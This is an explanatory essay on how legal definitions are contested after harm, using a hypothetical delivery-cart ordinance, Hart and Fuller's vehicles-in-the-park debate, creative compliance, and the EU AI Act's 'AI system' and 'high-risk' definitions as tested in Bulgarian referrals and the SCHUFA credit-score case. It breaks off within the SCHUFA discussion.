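# Writing AI rules that hold up when their definitions are disputed after an incident

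## How legal definitions are contested after harm

A legal definition fixes which people, products or acts a law covers, and so helps determine who owes a duty, who can claim compensation and who faces a fine. Laws on artificial intelligence depend on their definitions more than most, because phrases like "AI system" and "high-risk" had no settled legal meaning before legislators defined them. Few people outside compliance departments look at the wording until an accident, when each side looks for the reading that serves it best. This practice, called adversarial interpretation, is an ordinary and legitimate part of legal work.

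In a hypothetical case, a city requires anyone who runs a "self-directing delivery device" to insure it and log its movements. The ordinance defines the device as one that carries goods on public pavements "without continuous human control". A delivery cart runs into a pedestrian and breaks her hip. An employee across town was watching the cart on a screen, along with five others, and could have stopped it by pressing a button.

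The company has no insurance and no log. It argues that it needed neither because a person watched the whole journey, so human control was continuous. The pedestrian's lawyer answers that watching isn't controlling, since software chose the speed and the path and nobody touched anything. The city's transport regulator interprets control as the power to intervene in time, which an employee has over one cart but not over six. Under that interpretation, the ordinance applies to this company but not to firms with one employee per cart. The regulator had already told those firms in writing that the ordinance did not apply to them.

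None of these readings is silly, and a week before the accident nobody would have paid a lawyer to choose between them.

### Why an accident changes the reading

The most obvious reason people contest a legal definition after harm is money. In October 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide whether a dog counts as baggage. The question mattered only once the dog had escaped before an Iberia flight and its owner wanted compensation, because international rules cap what an airline owes for lost baggage. The Court ruled that pets are not excluded from the term "baggage", according to a press-release list kept by International Democracy Watch, so the cap applied.

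The facts of a dispute are also seldom the ones the drafters had in mind. The city council pictured a cart with a person steering it and a cart with nobody near it, but not one employee with six screens. Cases of the expected sort mostly settle or never arise, so courts see an unrepresentative sample. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) quotes the American jurist Karl Llewellyn, who compared litigated cases to "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" beside normal life. Judging definitions only by the disputes that reach a court therefore makes them look worse than they are.

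Hindsight also affects these disputes, because people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. Six carts per employee might have seemed like generous staffing before the accident, but it looks reckless afterwards. A judge is supposed to ask what "control" meant when the council enacted the ordinance, but cannot forget the broken hip. This mostly helps the injured party. Hindsight also makes a company's careful legal advice from two years earlier look like a plan to escape the law, whether or not it was one.

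### Kinds of definition, and where a party can attack

The council could have drafted its definition in several other ways. Each would have moved the argument to a different place without ending it.

| Kind of definition | The cart ordinance in that form | What the parties then argue about |
|---|---|---|
| By function | A device that moves "without continuous human control" | What counts as performing the function |
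| By technique | A device steered by a machine-learning model | Whether this software is of that type, when hand-written code could do the same job |
| By numerical threshold | A device heavier than 30 kilograms | How and when to weigh it, and what to do about a cart of 29.9 kilograms |
| By list | Any device named in a schedule | Whether a new product belongs under an old name |
| By intended use | A device that its maker intends for pavement deliveries | Whose intention counts, and whether the manual, the advertising or actual use proves it |

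Definitions based on function hold up best as technology changes, but parties can dispute the words that describe the function. US federal law defines a machine gun partly by what happens at "a single function of the trigger", and the Supreme Court's 2024 bump-stock ruling depended on the meaning of that phrase. Courts can assess intended use by looking at conduct rather than motives. In 2014 the International Court of Justice judged whether Japan was killing whales "for purposes of scientific research" by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. A numerical threshold is the easiest kind of definition to apply, but also the easiest to plan around. Statutes usually combine several kinds of definition, so a party that loses on one element can contest another.

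The company can dispute more than the definition. Its most ambitious argument is that the cart is not a self-directing device and so falls outside the ordinance's scope. If that fails, the company can look for an exemption, a clause that takes conduct out of a rule that would otherwise cover it. If the ordinance exempts trials, for example, the company may argue that the evening's run was a trial. It can also dispute the trigger, the event at which a duty begins, by saying that the cart had not yet "entered service" when it hit someone. Or it can concede all of that and dispute the remedy. Perhaps the ordinance provides for a fine payable to the city but gives the pedestrian no claim. Winning on scope ends the case under that law, while winning on remedy may spare the company from paying even though it is in breach.

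### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "No cart may exceed six kilometres an hour" is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit in advance and a court only has to find out how fast the cart went. "No cart may travel at an unreasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves much of the decision about what is allowed to a judge after the event. Unforeseen facts are a bigger problem for rules, which are fixed before those facts are known, while hindsight is a bigger problem for standards, because whoever decides what was reasonable already knows what happened. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, defended the rule-like side of law, arguing that language can, and sometimes should, limit a decision-maker's choices.

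In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a now-famous example to show how far a rule's words alone can settle what it covers. He asked his audience to imagine a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In his view, a judge applies the law as it is to cases in the core, but has to choose in the penumbra, relying partly on a view of what the law ought to be. Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who he thought took all law to be uncertain because they had focused too much on appeals over debatable cases.

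Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor, attacked the core rather than the penumbra. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park, and asked whether it would be a forbidden vehicle. According to Fuller, readers feel sure that cars are forbidden only because they have consulted the rule's purpose without noticing, since a noisy car conflicts with any purpose the rule could have, whether quiet or safety.

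Fuller's other, better example is a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Under the statute's literal wording, only the passenger is guilty. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger would have been unfaithful to the law.

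Schauer thinks the truck is a poor example for Fuller's purpose, because a truck that cannot move is arguably no longer a vehicle, in which case the rule's wording doesn't conflict with good sense. The sleeping passenger is a clearer example, because sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was asleep. Schauer also argues that the truck example undermines Fuller's own position. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought the vehicle rule relevant. The truck is troubling only because it is a vehicle, so the word has meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. That seems right about language, but it leaves open what a judge should do when the meaning is clear and the result is absurd. On Schauer's account, legal systems can reasonably differ in how tightly they bind judges to the letter. Theorists haven't settled the matter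 either. A reviewer of Schauer's article at Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, began it on Hart's side and finished on Fuller's.

Fuller's approach is close to what lawyers now call purposive interpretation, which chooses the reading that best serves the law's aim. Textual interpretation goes by the ordinary or technical meaning of the words when enacted, but people can dispute which of the two applies. Lawyers have some terms of their own, such as "replevin", whose meaning is clear only to them. Schauer points out that the harder words, such as "speech", "arms" and "searches", have both an everyday sense and a legal sense. He mentions that umpires in baseball's two leagues used to call strikes differently under the same written rule, because each followed his own league's practice. In technology law, engineers are another community with its own usage. "Control" has an everyday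 sense and an engineering sense, and each side in the cart case will find an expert witness to support the sense that helps it.

### Who decides in the European Union

When a dispute over EU law comes before a national court, that court can ask the European Court of Justice what the text means, and a court of last resort generally must. The national court then applies the answer to the facts. The Court of Justice looks at wording, context and purpose. Lord Slynn, who had sat on the Court, told an Oxford audience in 1992 that it generally starts with the literal method but prefers the scheme of the legislation and, above all, its purpose.

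*Interpretation of EU Law* (Max-EuP 2012), an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law, says the EU's Court of Justice looks to a law's purpose partly because it serves many legal cultures and languages, which limits how far it can rely on common usage. The entry also warns that a law's purposes can conflict. If a law aims at both a free market and protection from harm, a company can cite the first aim and a victim the second, both from the same preamble, so appealing to purpose doesn't settle the dispute.

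Legal definitions can also be disputed when their translations differ. EU legislation exists in 24 official languages, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treats all versions as equal. When they diverge, it interprets the provision by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. Van der Jeught (2026), in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, describes one such divergence. A 2014 regulation kept state aid from companies "in difficulty" but was more lenient toward small firms less than three years old. The Romanian text had "at least" where the other versions had "less than", which reversed the test. Two Romanian companies, thirteen and eighteen years old, each received about €1,945 in pandemic aid. The Commission corrected the text in 2021, and the Romanian authorities asked for the money back.

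In *On Air Media*, decided in October 2025, the Court ruled that the correction applied from the beginning, because two incompatible versions of one law cannot both be in force. It still let the companies keep the money, because the Romanian wording had been clear, the authorities had relied on it too, and nothing in it gave a reader reason to check the other languages. Van der Jeught finds this hard to reconcile with older judgments, which imply that a person cannot safely rely on one language version alone. In a dispute, then, clear wording in a party's own language may protect money already received, but it will not determine what the law means.

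### Who decides in the United States

American courts start with the ordinary meaning a statute's words had when it was enacted, and often decide the case on that alone. A criminal defendant has two further arguments.

The rule of lenity resolves real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, generally after the other tools of interpretation have failed. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines was charged under a statute on stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction, reasoning that "vehicle" in everyday speech brings to mind something that runs on land, and that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. Schauer is almost certain that Hart took his example of vehicles in a park from this case.

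A defendant who brings a vagueness challenge goes further, claiming that the law is too unclear for people to obey or for officials to enforce fairly. A court that agrees strikes the provision down instead of narrowing it, as the Supreme Court did in 2015 with one clause in the federal definition of "violent felony". Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws. But when one definition applies to both civil and criminal penalties, they may apply lenity to it even in a civil case, so adding a criminal penalty may narrow the definition in civil cases too.

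A regulator's reading of a disputed statutory term now carries less weight in US federal courts. From 1984, these courts followed *Chevron*, a case about whether a regulation fitted the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court ended this strong form of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now find the best reading themselves and cannot defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous.

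An agency can still influence how a court reads a statute in two ways. First, its view can persuade the court. Under the old tests, which the Supreme Court repeated, the weight of that view depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is, and how consistent it is with what the agency said before and after. Courts have traditionally given the most respect to readings that date from about the time of enactment and have not changed since, so a regulator that first announces its theory of six carts in a brief after the accident starts from a weak position. Second, Congress can expressly give the agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. If that is the best reading of the statute, the court only enforces the limits of that grant and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

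An agency that defines a term in this way has written a regulation, and someone will eventually dispute the regulation's words as well. The Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) governs such disputes. James Kisor, a veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to 1983, and the outcome depended on the meaning of "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs rule. The Court declined to abolish deference to agencies on their own regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) noted within days that the Court had stressed the limits of that deference. A judge must first consider the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose. The agency's reading counts only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous, the reading is reasonable, and its character and context justify giving it weight. A position that the agency adopts for the convenience of a lawsuit does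 not qualify. Both decisions concern federal agencies in federal courts. State judges who read a state AI law follow their own state's practice.

### Who decides between states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how to interpret treaties. It has 119 parties, but its reach is wider because it largely writes down custom that already bound states, according to LegaCarta, a treaty database of the International Trade Centre. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The article does not rank text and purpose, and lawyers on both sides of a dispute make use of this. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one.

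Under the same article, interpreters also consider the parties' later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and their later practice if it shows that they agree on that meaning. A state that stays silent while another stretches a definition may be helping to establish that practice. Under Article 32, interpreters can use the drafting history to confirm a reading, but they can use it to determine one only where the ordinary method leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Article 33 deals with treaties in several languages much as EU law does. The authentic versions have equal authority, and where they differ the interpreter looks for the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's purpose. According to Pellet's *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, most cases before international tribunals involve questions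 of this sort. Many treaty disputes never reach a tribunal, though, because no court has jurisdiction unless the states have agreed to it.

### Creative compliance

The cart company may have put one employee in front of six screens because that was cheap. It may also have done so because a lawyer had read the ordinance and worked out the least supervision that someone could call "continuous human control". McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, drawing on research with Christopher Whelan into British accounting, calls the second practice creative compliance: arranging conduct to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its aim. Its practitioners look for gaps, for exemptions into which they can fit their business, and for rigid definitions and thresholds. The more exact the wording, the better it serves as a recipe. (The reverse exists too. Meers, Halliday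 and Tomlinson (2023), in *Creative Non-compliance*, studied people who broke the letter of Britain's Covid lockdown rules and claimed to be keeping their spirit.)

In her smallest example, British employers avoided payroll contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When Parliament extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange", employers switched to paying them in fine wine.

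A British parent company had to include its subsidiaries, and their debts, in its accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent held more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So a parent would take half the shares, give its bank the other half, and let each appoint half the directors. The parent's directors got two votes each, and the bank's got one. This arrangement, called an orphan subsidiary, let the parent run the company without meeting either test and leave the company's debts out of its published accounts.

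A case that the government won in 1981 is partly to blame for companies leaving orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. Prosecutors won convictions against directors who had included in their accounts a company that they had not fully acquired but said they effectively controlled. The Department of Trade stressed that companies must keep strictly to the statutory definitions. Companies with orphan subsidiaries later cited the case to argue that the law required them to leave the orphans out. If a regulator insists on the literal wording of a rule in one dispute, companies may use the same argument against it in a later one.

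In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one, based on whether the parent company actually exercised control, and chose not to define it further. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures split 50/50 and said that neither partner exercised control.

McBarnet argues that standards, which accountants call principles, are harder to evade than rules at first but tend to decay into rules. Companies ask for guidance, the guidance contains examples, and lawyers study the examples to find out what will pass. When British judges struck down one tax scheme and remarked that its transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch", the designers of later schemes added a business purpose and a longer timetable. Regulators also hesitate to use broad powers because they fear losing in court. The panel that policed British accounts after 1991 could reject accounts that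 complied with the letter of the rules but did not give a "true and fair view", yet in its first decade it never used that power to stop a creative scheme.

Critics of broad principles also have a case. Companies and their advisers complained that powers based on such principles were uncertain, applied to past conduct, and left too much to officials. McBarnet accepts that the uncertainty is a real concern, but replies that lawmakers turned to principles only because companies had abused the specific rules. She wants companies and the lawyers who advise them to change their attitude, which may be the right remedy, but a drafter cannot write it into a definitions clause.

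## "AI system" and "high-risk" before the EU's highest court

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. To count as one, a product must be an AI system under Article 3(1) and fall into a category that Article 6 treats as high-risk. A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice about a program that might fail either test. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court*, a news summary from January 2026, the judge wants to know whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that automatically simulates a road accident from data an expert enters.

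MLex gave no case number, but its report almost certainly concerns the case in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, an entry on a site that tracks requests to the Court. In both, the judge also asks the unusual question of whether EU cartel rules stop a court from relying on software made for a market outside the EU if its user has adapted it to EU requirements.

Two Bulgarian insurers, DZI – Obshto Zastrahovane and ZK Lev Ins, are in litigation before the Sofia District Court. An expert used the program to produce the report on which the court would base its judgment. He adapted the program to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The judge sent ten questions to the EU's highest court, which EU Law Radar reduces to three: whether the Act covers software that helps an expert rather than a judge, how much explanation it requires, and whether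 a court can ask these questions yet. EU Law Radar still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

The judge describes the program as one that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Because of the "or", this description covers everything from a spreadsheet to a neural network, and the answer may depend on which the expert was using.

### Article 3(1), element by element

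Article 96 of the Act required the European Commission to explain how the definition applies. The resulting *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding. Article 96 gives the Commission no power to alter the definition, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A judge in Sofia may or may not find the guidelines persuasive. Companies will follow them anyway because they have little else to plan by, and will cite them as proof of good faith after an accident.

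Five of the elements give a lawyer little to work with.

| Element | The Commission's reading | The accident simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software | Nobody could seriously deny it |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Self-learning in use, which "may" makes optional | A program that never learns after its sale can still qualify |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals internal to the system, which can differ from its intended purpose | One side says the goal is to find the collision that best fits the skid marks. The other says the program solves equations and has no goal |
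| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones | An estimate of a car's speed fits, though the other side can object that nobody predicts the past |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The system is not passive | The report may decide who pays, but only by way of a human reader |

Autonomy looks like a more promising argument for a party that wants to escape the Act, because the expert typed in the data, but a system that needs manual inputs still qualifies if it generates an output that no human has exactly specified. Article 3(1) requires a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which sets no minimum. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supplies a low one: "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes this to exclude only systems designed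 to run under full manual control.

That describes the simulator, and arguably a pocket calculator too. The expert's later checks don't help the software's maker, because the words concern how the system was designed to operate, not how closely anyone supervised it. The maker's best argument is that the Commission goes on to write of "some reasonable degree of independence". But "reasonable" appears in neither Article 3(1) nor the phrase the Commission quotes from the recital.

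Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, compare this with a textbook meaning of autonomy, the extent to which a system relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designer built in. They find that the Act's version is closer to automation and plays only a secondary part. That seems right, because if nearly all software is autonomous in the Act's sense, the remaining element has to separate AI from other software.

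### "Infers how to generate outputs"

The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The word "how" matters because any program derives a result from an input, but on the Commission's reading an AI system has also derived its method of doing so, mainly while its developers were building it. Recital 12 lists two kinds of technique that make this possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". In the second, a program reasons from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

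An expert system consists of rules that people wrote, so the second family and the exclusion overlap. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), it is unclear why the Commission includes such systems, given what it excludes, and at what point one would drop out of scope. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) takes the narrow view that rule-based systems written by humans fall outside the Act even when they are complex and the risks are high. It also reports the purposive objection that complex rules can be as opaque as a trained model.

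The Commission lists four kinds of software that may infer a little but fall outside the definition:

- tools that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database
- classical heuristics, meaning hand-written rules of thumb
- simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The Commission's examples don't fit together well. Search methods count as an AI technique, but a chess program that searches ahead using a hand-written scoring rule does not count as AI. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis are a "prominent example" of AI, yet a later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission says that optimisation tools can infer without going beyond basic data processing, whereas recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as what goes beyond it. The Commission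 also suggests that many years of established use may be a sign that a system only does basic data processing, so a technique could stop counting as AI after being used for long enough.

The drafting history is no clearer. Poretschkin and Naeven recount that the Commission's first draft listed techniques in an annex, including general statistical methods, and that critics objected that it would cover much conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, replaced the annex with recitals that classed logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, as machine learning. The final Act dropped the list. The guidelines then mention logistic regression in a paragraph on what falls outside the definition, but Poretschkin and Naeven find that the wording can be read as either including or excluding it.

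Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, argue that the criterion "infer how to generate outputs" is vague when applied to real software and tracks technical sophistication, which is a poor guide to danger. Technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes, and one of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They also warn of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company designs its product to fall under lighter rules. They see this as a particular risk where a rule-based system contains results first obtained by machine learning.

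### Five versions of the simulator

Poretschkin and Naeven offer a scale for judging what counts as an AI system. At level 0, humans specify every step from input to output. At level 1, the system uses data to set the numbers in a formula humans chose, and at level 2 it uses data to select among structures humans listed. At level 3, it builds the structure from data, as when it grows a decision tree. At level 4, which includes neural networks, it also learns how to represent its inputs. They think level 3 and above closely match the recital's phrase about deriving "models or algorithms" from data, while levels 1 and 2 are debatable.

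The simulator could sit almost anywhere on that scale. The versions below are hypothetical, and they would all print a speed and a diagram.

| How the program works | The maker's argument | The other side's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers typed in the laws of motion and every constant | Humans defined all the rules | Physics is encoded expert knowledge, as in a diagnostic expert system |
| The same equations, with tyre friction fitted to crash tests | The guidelines exclude physics-based systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters | The program derived part of its model from data, which is the recital's own test |
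| The same equations, with a neural network replacing the slowest calculation | The guidelines exclude tools that merely accelerate a traditional simulation | That assumes equally good results, and a small error could decide who was speeding |
| A neural network trained on past crashes estimates speed from photographs of the damage | Very little | This is machine learning, and it answers the disputed question directly |
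| Engineers train that network, then copy its findings into fixed tables | The finished product contains only human-written rules | Humans did not define those rules "solely" |

The hand-coded version probably falls outside the Act, because otherwise the exclusion for human rules would exclude hardly anything. The photograph version almost certainly falls inside it. The version with fitted friction is harder to classify, because the guidelines suggest it is excluded and the wording of recital 12 suggests it is not. The maker would quote the Commission's passage on physics, but the Commission justifies that exclusion on the ground that such adjustments improve computational performance, and its example is a weather model that runs faster. A friction value learned from data changes the speed that the expert reports to the judge without making the simulation faster.

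Copying the tables is the arbitrage that Meinel and colleagues worry about, and it is creative compliance if the maker does it to stay outside the Act. Poretschkin and Naeven reach a related conclusion from credit-scoring models they built. They find that a court would have to examine the whole workflow, and that the part human experts play during development can change whether the Act applies. So a company that wants to stay outside the Act has a motive to put an engineer between the training data and the product, and to keep a record of it.

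Meinel and colleagues would shift the focus from technical complexity to "limited controllability". This is attractive here because the expert in Sofia changed the default settings of a program that he did not write and, on EU Law Radar's account, cannot fully explain. Whether the program contains a neural network or ten thousand lines of old code makes little difference to the insurer that loses because of it. But people would also dispute controllability after an accident. The maker can read the source code and the expert cannot, so the answer depends on whose control counts.

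### From AI system to high-risk

If the Court decides that the simulator is an AI system, its maker still has a good chance of facing no requirements under the Act, because by the Commission's account the vast majority of AI systems face none.

Article 6 offers two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs outside assessment. A simulator that runs on an expert's computer is neither. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed this route when it amended the Act in July 2026. Under its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or performance do not count. Because the provider determines the purpose, a person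 injured in an accident will have to argue against the company's own statement of it.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Nearly every phrase of its entry on the administration of justice is open to dispute. The entry covers AI systems "intended" for use by a judicial authority, or by someone else "on their behalf", to help that authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts.

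EU Law Radar thinks that, read literally, the entry does not cover the software, because a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority and his software was not bought to interpret law. That reading gives little attention to the words "on their behalf". An expert whom the court appoints, and whose report it uses to establish what happened, is arguably acting for the court. The maker has a stronger textual argument based on the word "and". If a system must help with the facts, the law and the application of one to the other, a crash simulator falls outside the entry because it does not deal with the law. The opposing lawyer would reply that hardly any product does all three, so the entry must cover tools that do one of them.

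The word "intended" is harder to apply. The Act defines intended purpose as the use for which "the provider" intends the system, and this provider did not intend its program for the EU market. The Act could still apply, because the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers deployers located in the EU, which would include a professional expert in Sofia, and foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU. But it is harder to claim that the provider had judges in mind if it did not intend the program for the EU market. A brochure offering the program to forensic experts would considerably strengthen that claim.

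Reading the entry in light of its purpose supports the opposite conclusion. Recital 61 justifies the entry by "the risks of potential biases, errors and opacity", and as EU Law Radar observes, those risks are the same whichever participant in the trial runs the software. The site also cites the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, which did not treat a similar division of labour as decisive. The Court tends to prefer purpose to wording, so the literal reading may not protect the maker.

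Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or perform a preparatory task.

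Reconstructing a collision is hardly procedural, and it does not look for patterns in earlier decisions. The second condition depends on the order of events. An expert who calculated the speed by hand and then ran the program to refine it could argue that the condition is met, but the Sofia expert ran the program first and then checked it. The fourth condition fits best, because the expert uses the simulation to prepare an opinion, which the court then uses to prepare its judgment. But the referring judge describes the report as the one "on the basis of which the court will deliver its final judicial decision", and it would be strange to call the simulation preparatory and harmless if the outcome rests on it. The parties could also disagree about whether meeting one of the four conditions is enough, or whether the system must also be shown to lack material influence.

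The Commission also published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Seeks Feedback on High-Risk AI Classification Guidelines* (2026).

### Three requests from one court

The Sofia District Court has sent the Court of Justice at least three requests that bear on this subject. The oldest, C-806/24, dates from November 2024. In that case, the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer identified as FB over sums that include compensation for a contract the company ended because of unpaid bills. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists seventeen questions, including whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoices, whether the court may demand the source code, and whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards"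 must take part in automated decision-making.

C-806/24 and C-245/25 both rely on Article 86. *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) explains that this article gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The right exists only where a decision is based on the output of a high-risk AI system and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, May 2026) concluded that neither request could succeed on Article 86 yet, and that both had structural problems besides timing.

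Some of those problems are easy to find. Phone billing is not on the Annex III list, and software that multiplies a tariff by a number of months may not be an AI system. Article 86 gives rights to people affected by a decision, but the judge in the insurers' case treats it as a rule of evidence, asking how thoroughly an expert must check a program before a court may use the expert's report. The question about cartel rules is stranger still, because the published account describes no price-fixing.

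The Court can refuse to answer. In July 2025 the same judge's court sent a further request in the phone dispute, C-502/25. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that on 18 December 2025 the Court found the request manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information. A referring court must explain why it needs an answer and how the EU provisions relate to the national law in the case. The Court could also find the request in the insurers' case inadmissible, which would leave the simulator unclassified.

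If the Court does answer, its answer on explanation may matter most. The judge asks whether the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm for all the calculations and assumptions made". EU Law Radar reasons that a yes would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose that much, while a no would make what a litigant can learn depend on the licence agreement.

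### Harm before the duties begin

In two of the ten questions in C-245/25, the judge asks whether a court may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before its start date and continue to have effects after it.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but on 7 May the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to December 2027, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reported. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the regulation's recitals, the duties were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities and assessment procedures were slow to be set up.

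Someone harmed by an Annex III system in the spring of 2027 therefore can't claim that its provider breached the Act's risk management duties or its deployer the human oversight duties, because those duties won't apply yet. She would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, contract, product liability or data protection. She could still invoke the Act's bans on certain practices, which have applied since February 2025, as has its definition of an AI system. So courts may have to interpret that definition, in Article 3(1), well before they can enforce most of the rules that depend on it.

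Article 86, the right to an explanation, is a harder case. It was also originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and a claimant could argue that it is separate from the postponed duties and began on time. The company would answer that the right exists only for high-risk systems, and that no system is high-risk until the rules that classify it apply. The company seems to have the stronger argument, though a court that interprets laws by their purpose might be reluctant to accept that a right is in force but nobody can use it.

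Older products may avoid the duties for longer, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's guidelines, written before the delay, give the cut-off as 2 August 2026. The exemption gives providers a reason to release early and then describe each update as minor. The simulator's maker could also rely on it, and its opponent would ask whether the expert's adaptation to European standards was a significant change.

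For software used as evidence, it also matters which event's date a court uses to decide whether these duties apply. The collision between the insured cars happened before any of them did. But a judge in 2028 may be deciding who caused a crash in 2025, using a report that an expert has just generated with the software. The software's maker will point to the date of the crash, while the party that loses because of the report will say that the relevant event is the software's use in court.

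## When software advises and a person decides: credit scores and Colorado's AI law

Companies whose software contributed to a harmful decision often reply that the software only advised and a person decided. This is sometimes true, but it also lets the software's maker blame its customer, and the customer blame an employee who was free to ignore the advice. A law that covers software because of its part in a decision has to specify how large that part must be, and Europe, Colorado and California have given quite different answers.

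### A credit score that was itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, began when a lender refused a woman a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people by estimating how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. The woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

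The reply mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Someone who faces such a decision can also demand an explanation of its logic. On SCHUFA's account, its automated score wasn't a decision, and the lender's decision to refuse might not be solely automated.

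The Court of Justice disagreed. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. "Solely" was then easy to satisfy, since no human calculates the score. The Court found the effect significant because, according to the German court, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

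The Court's practical reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them and calling the score preparatory.

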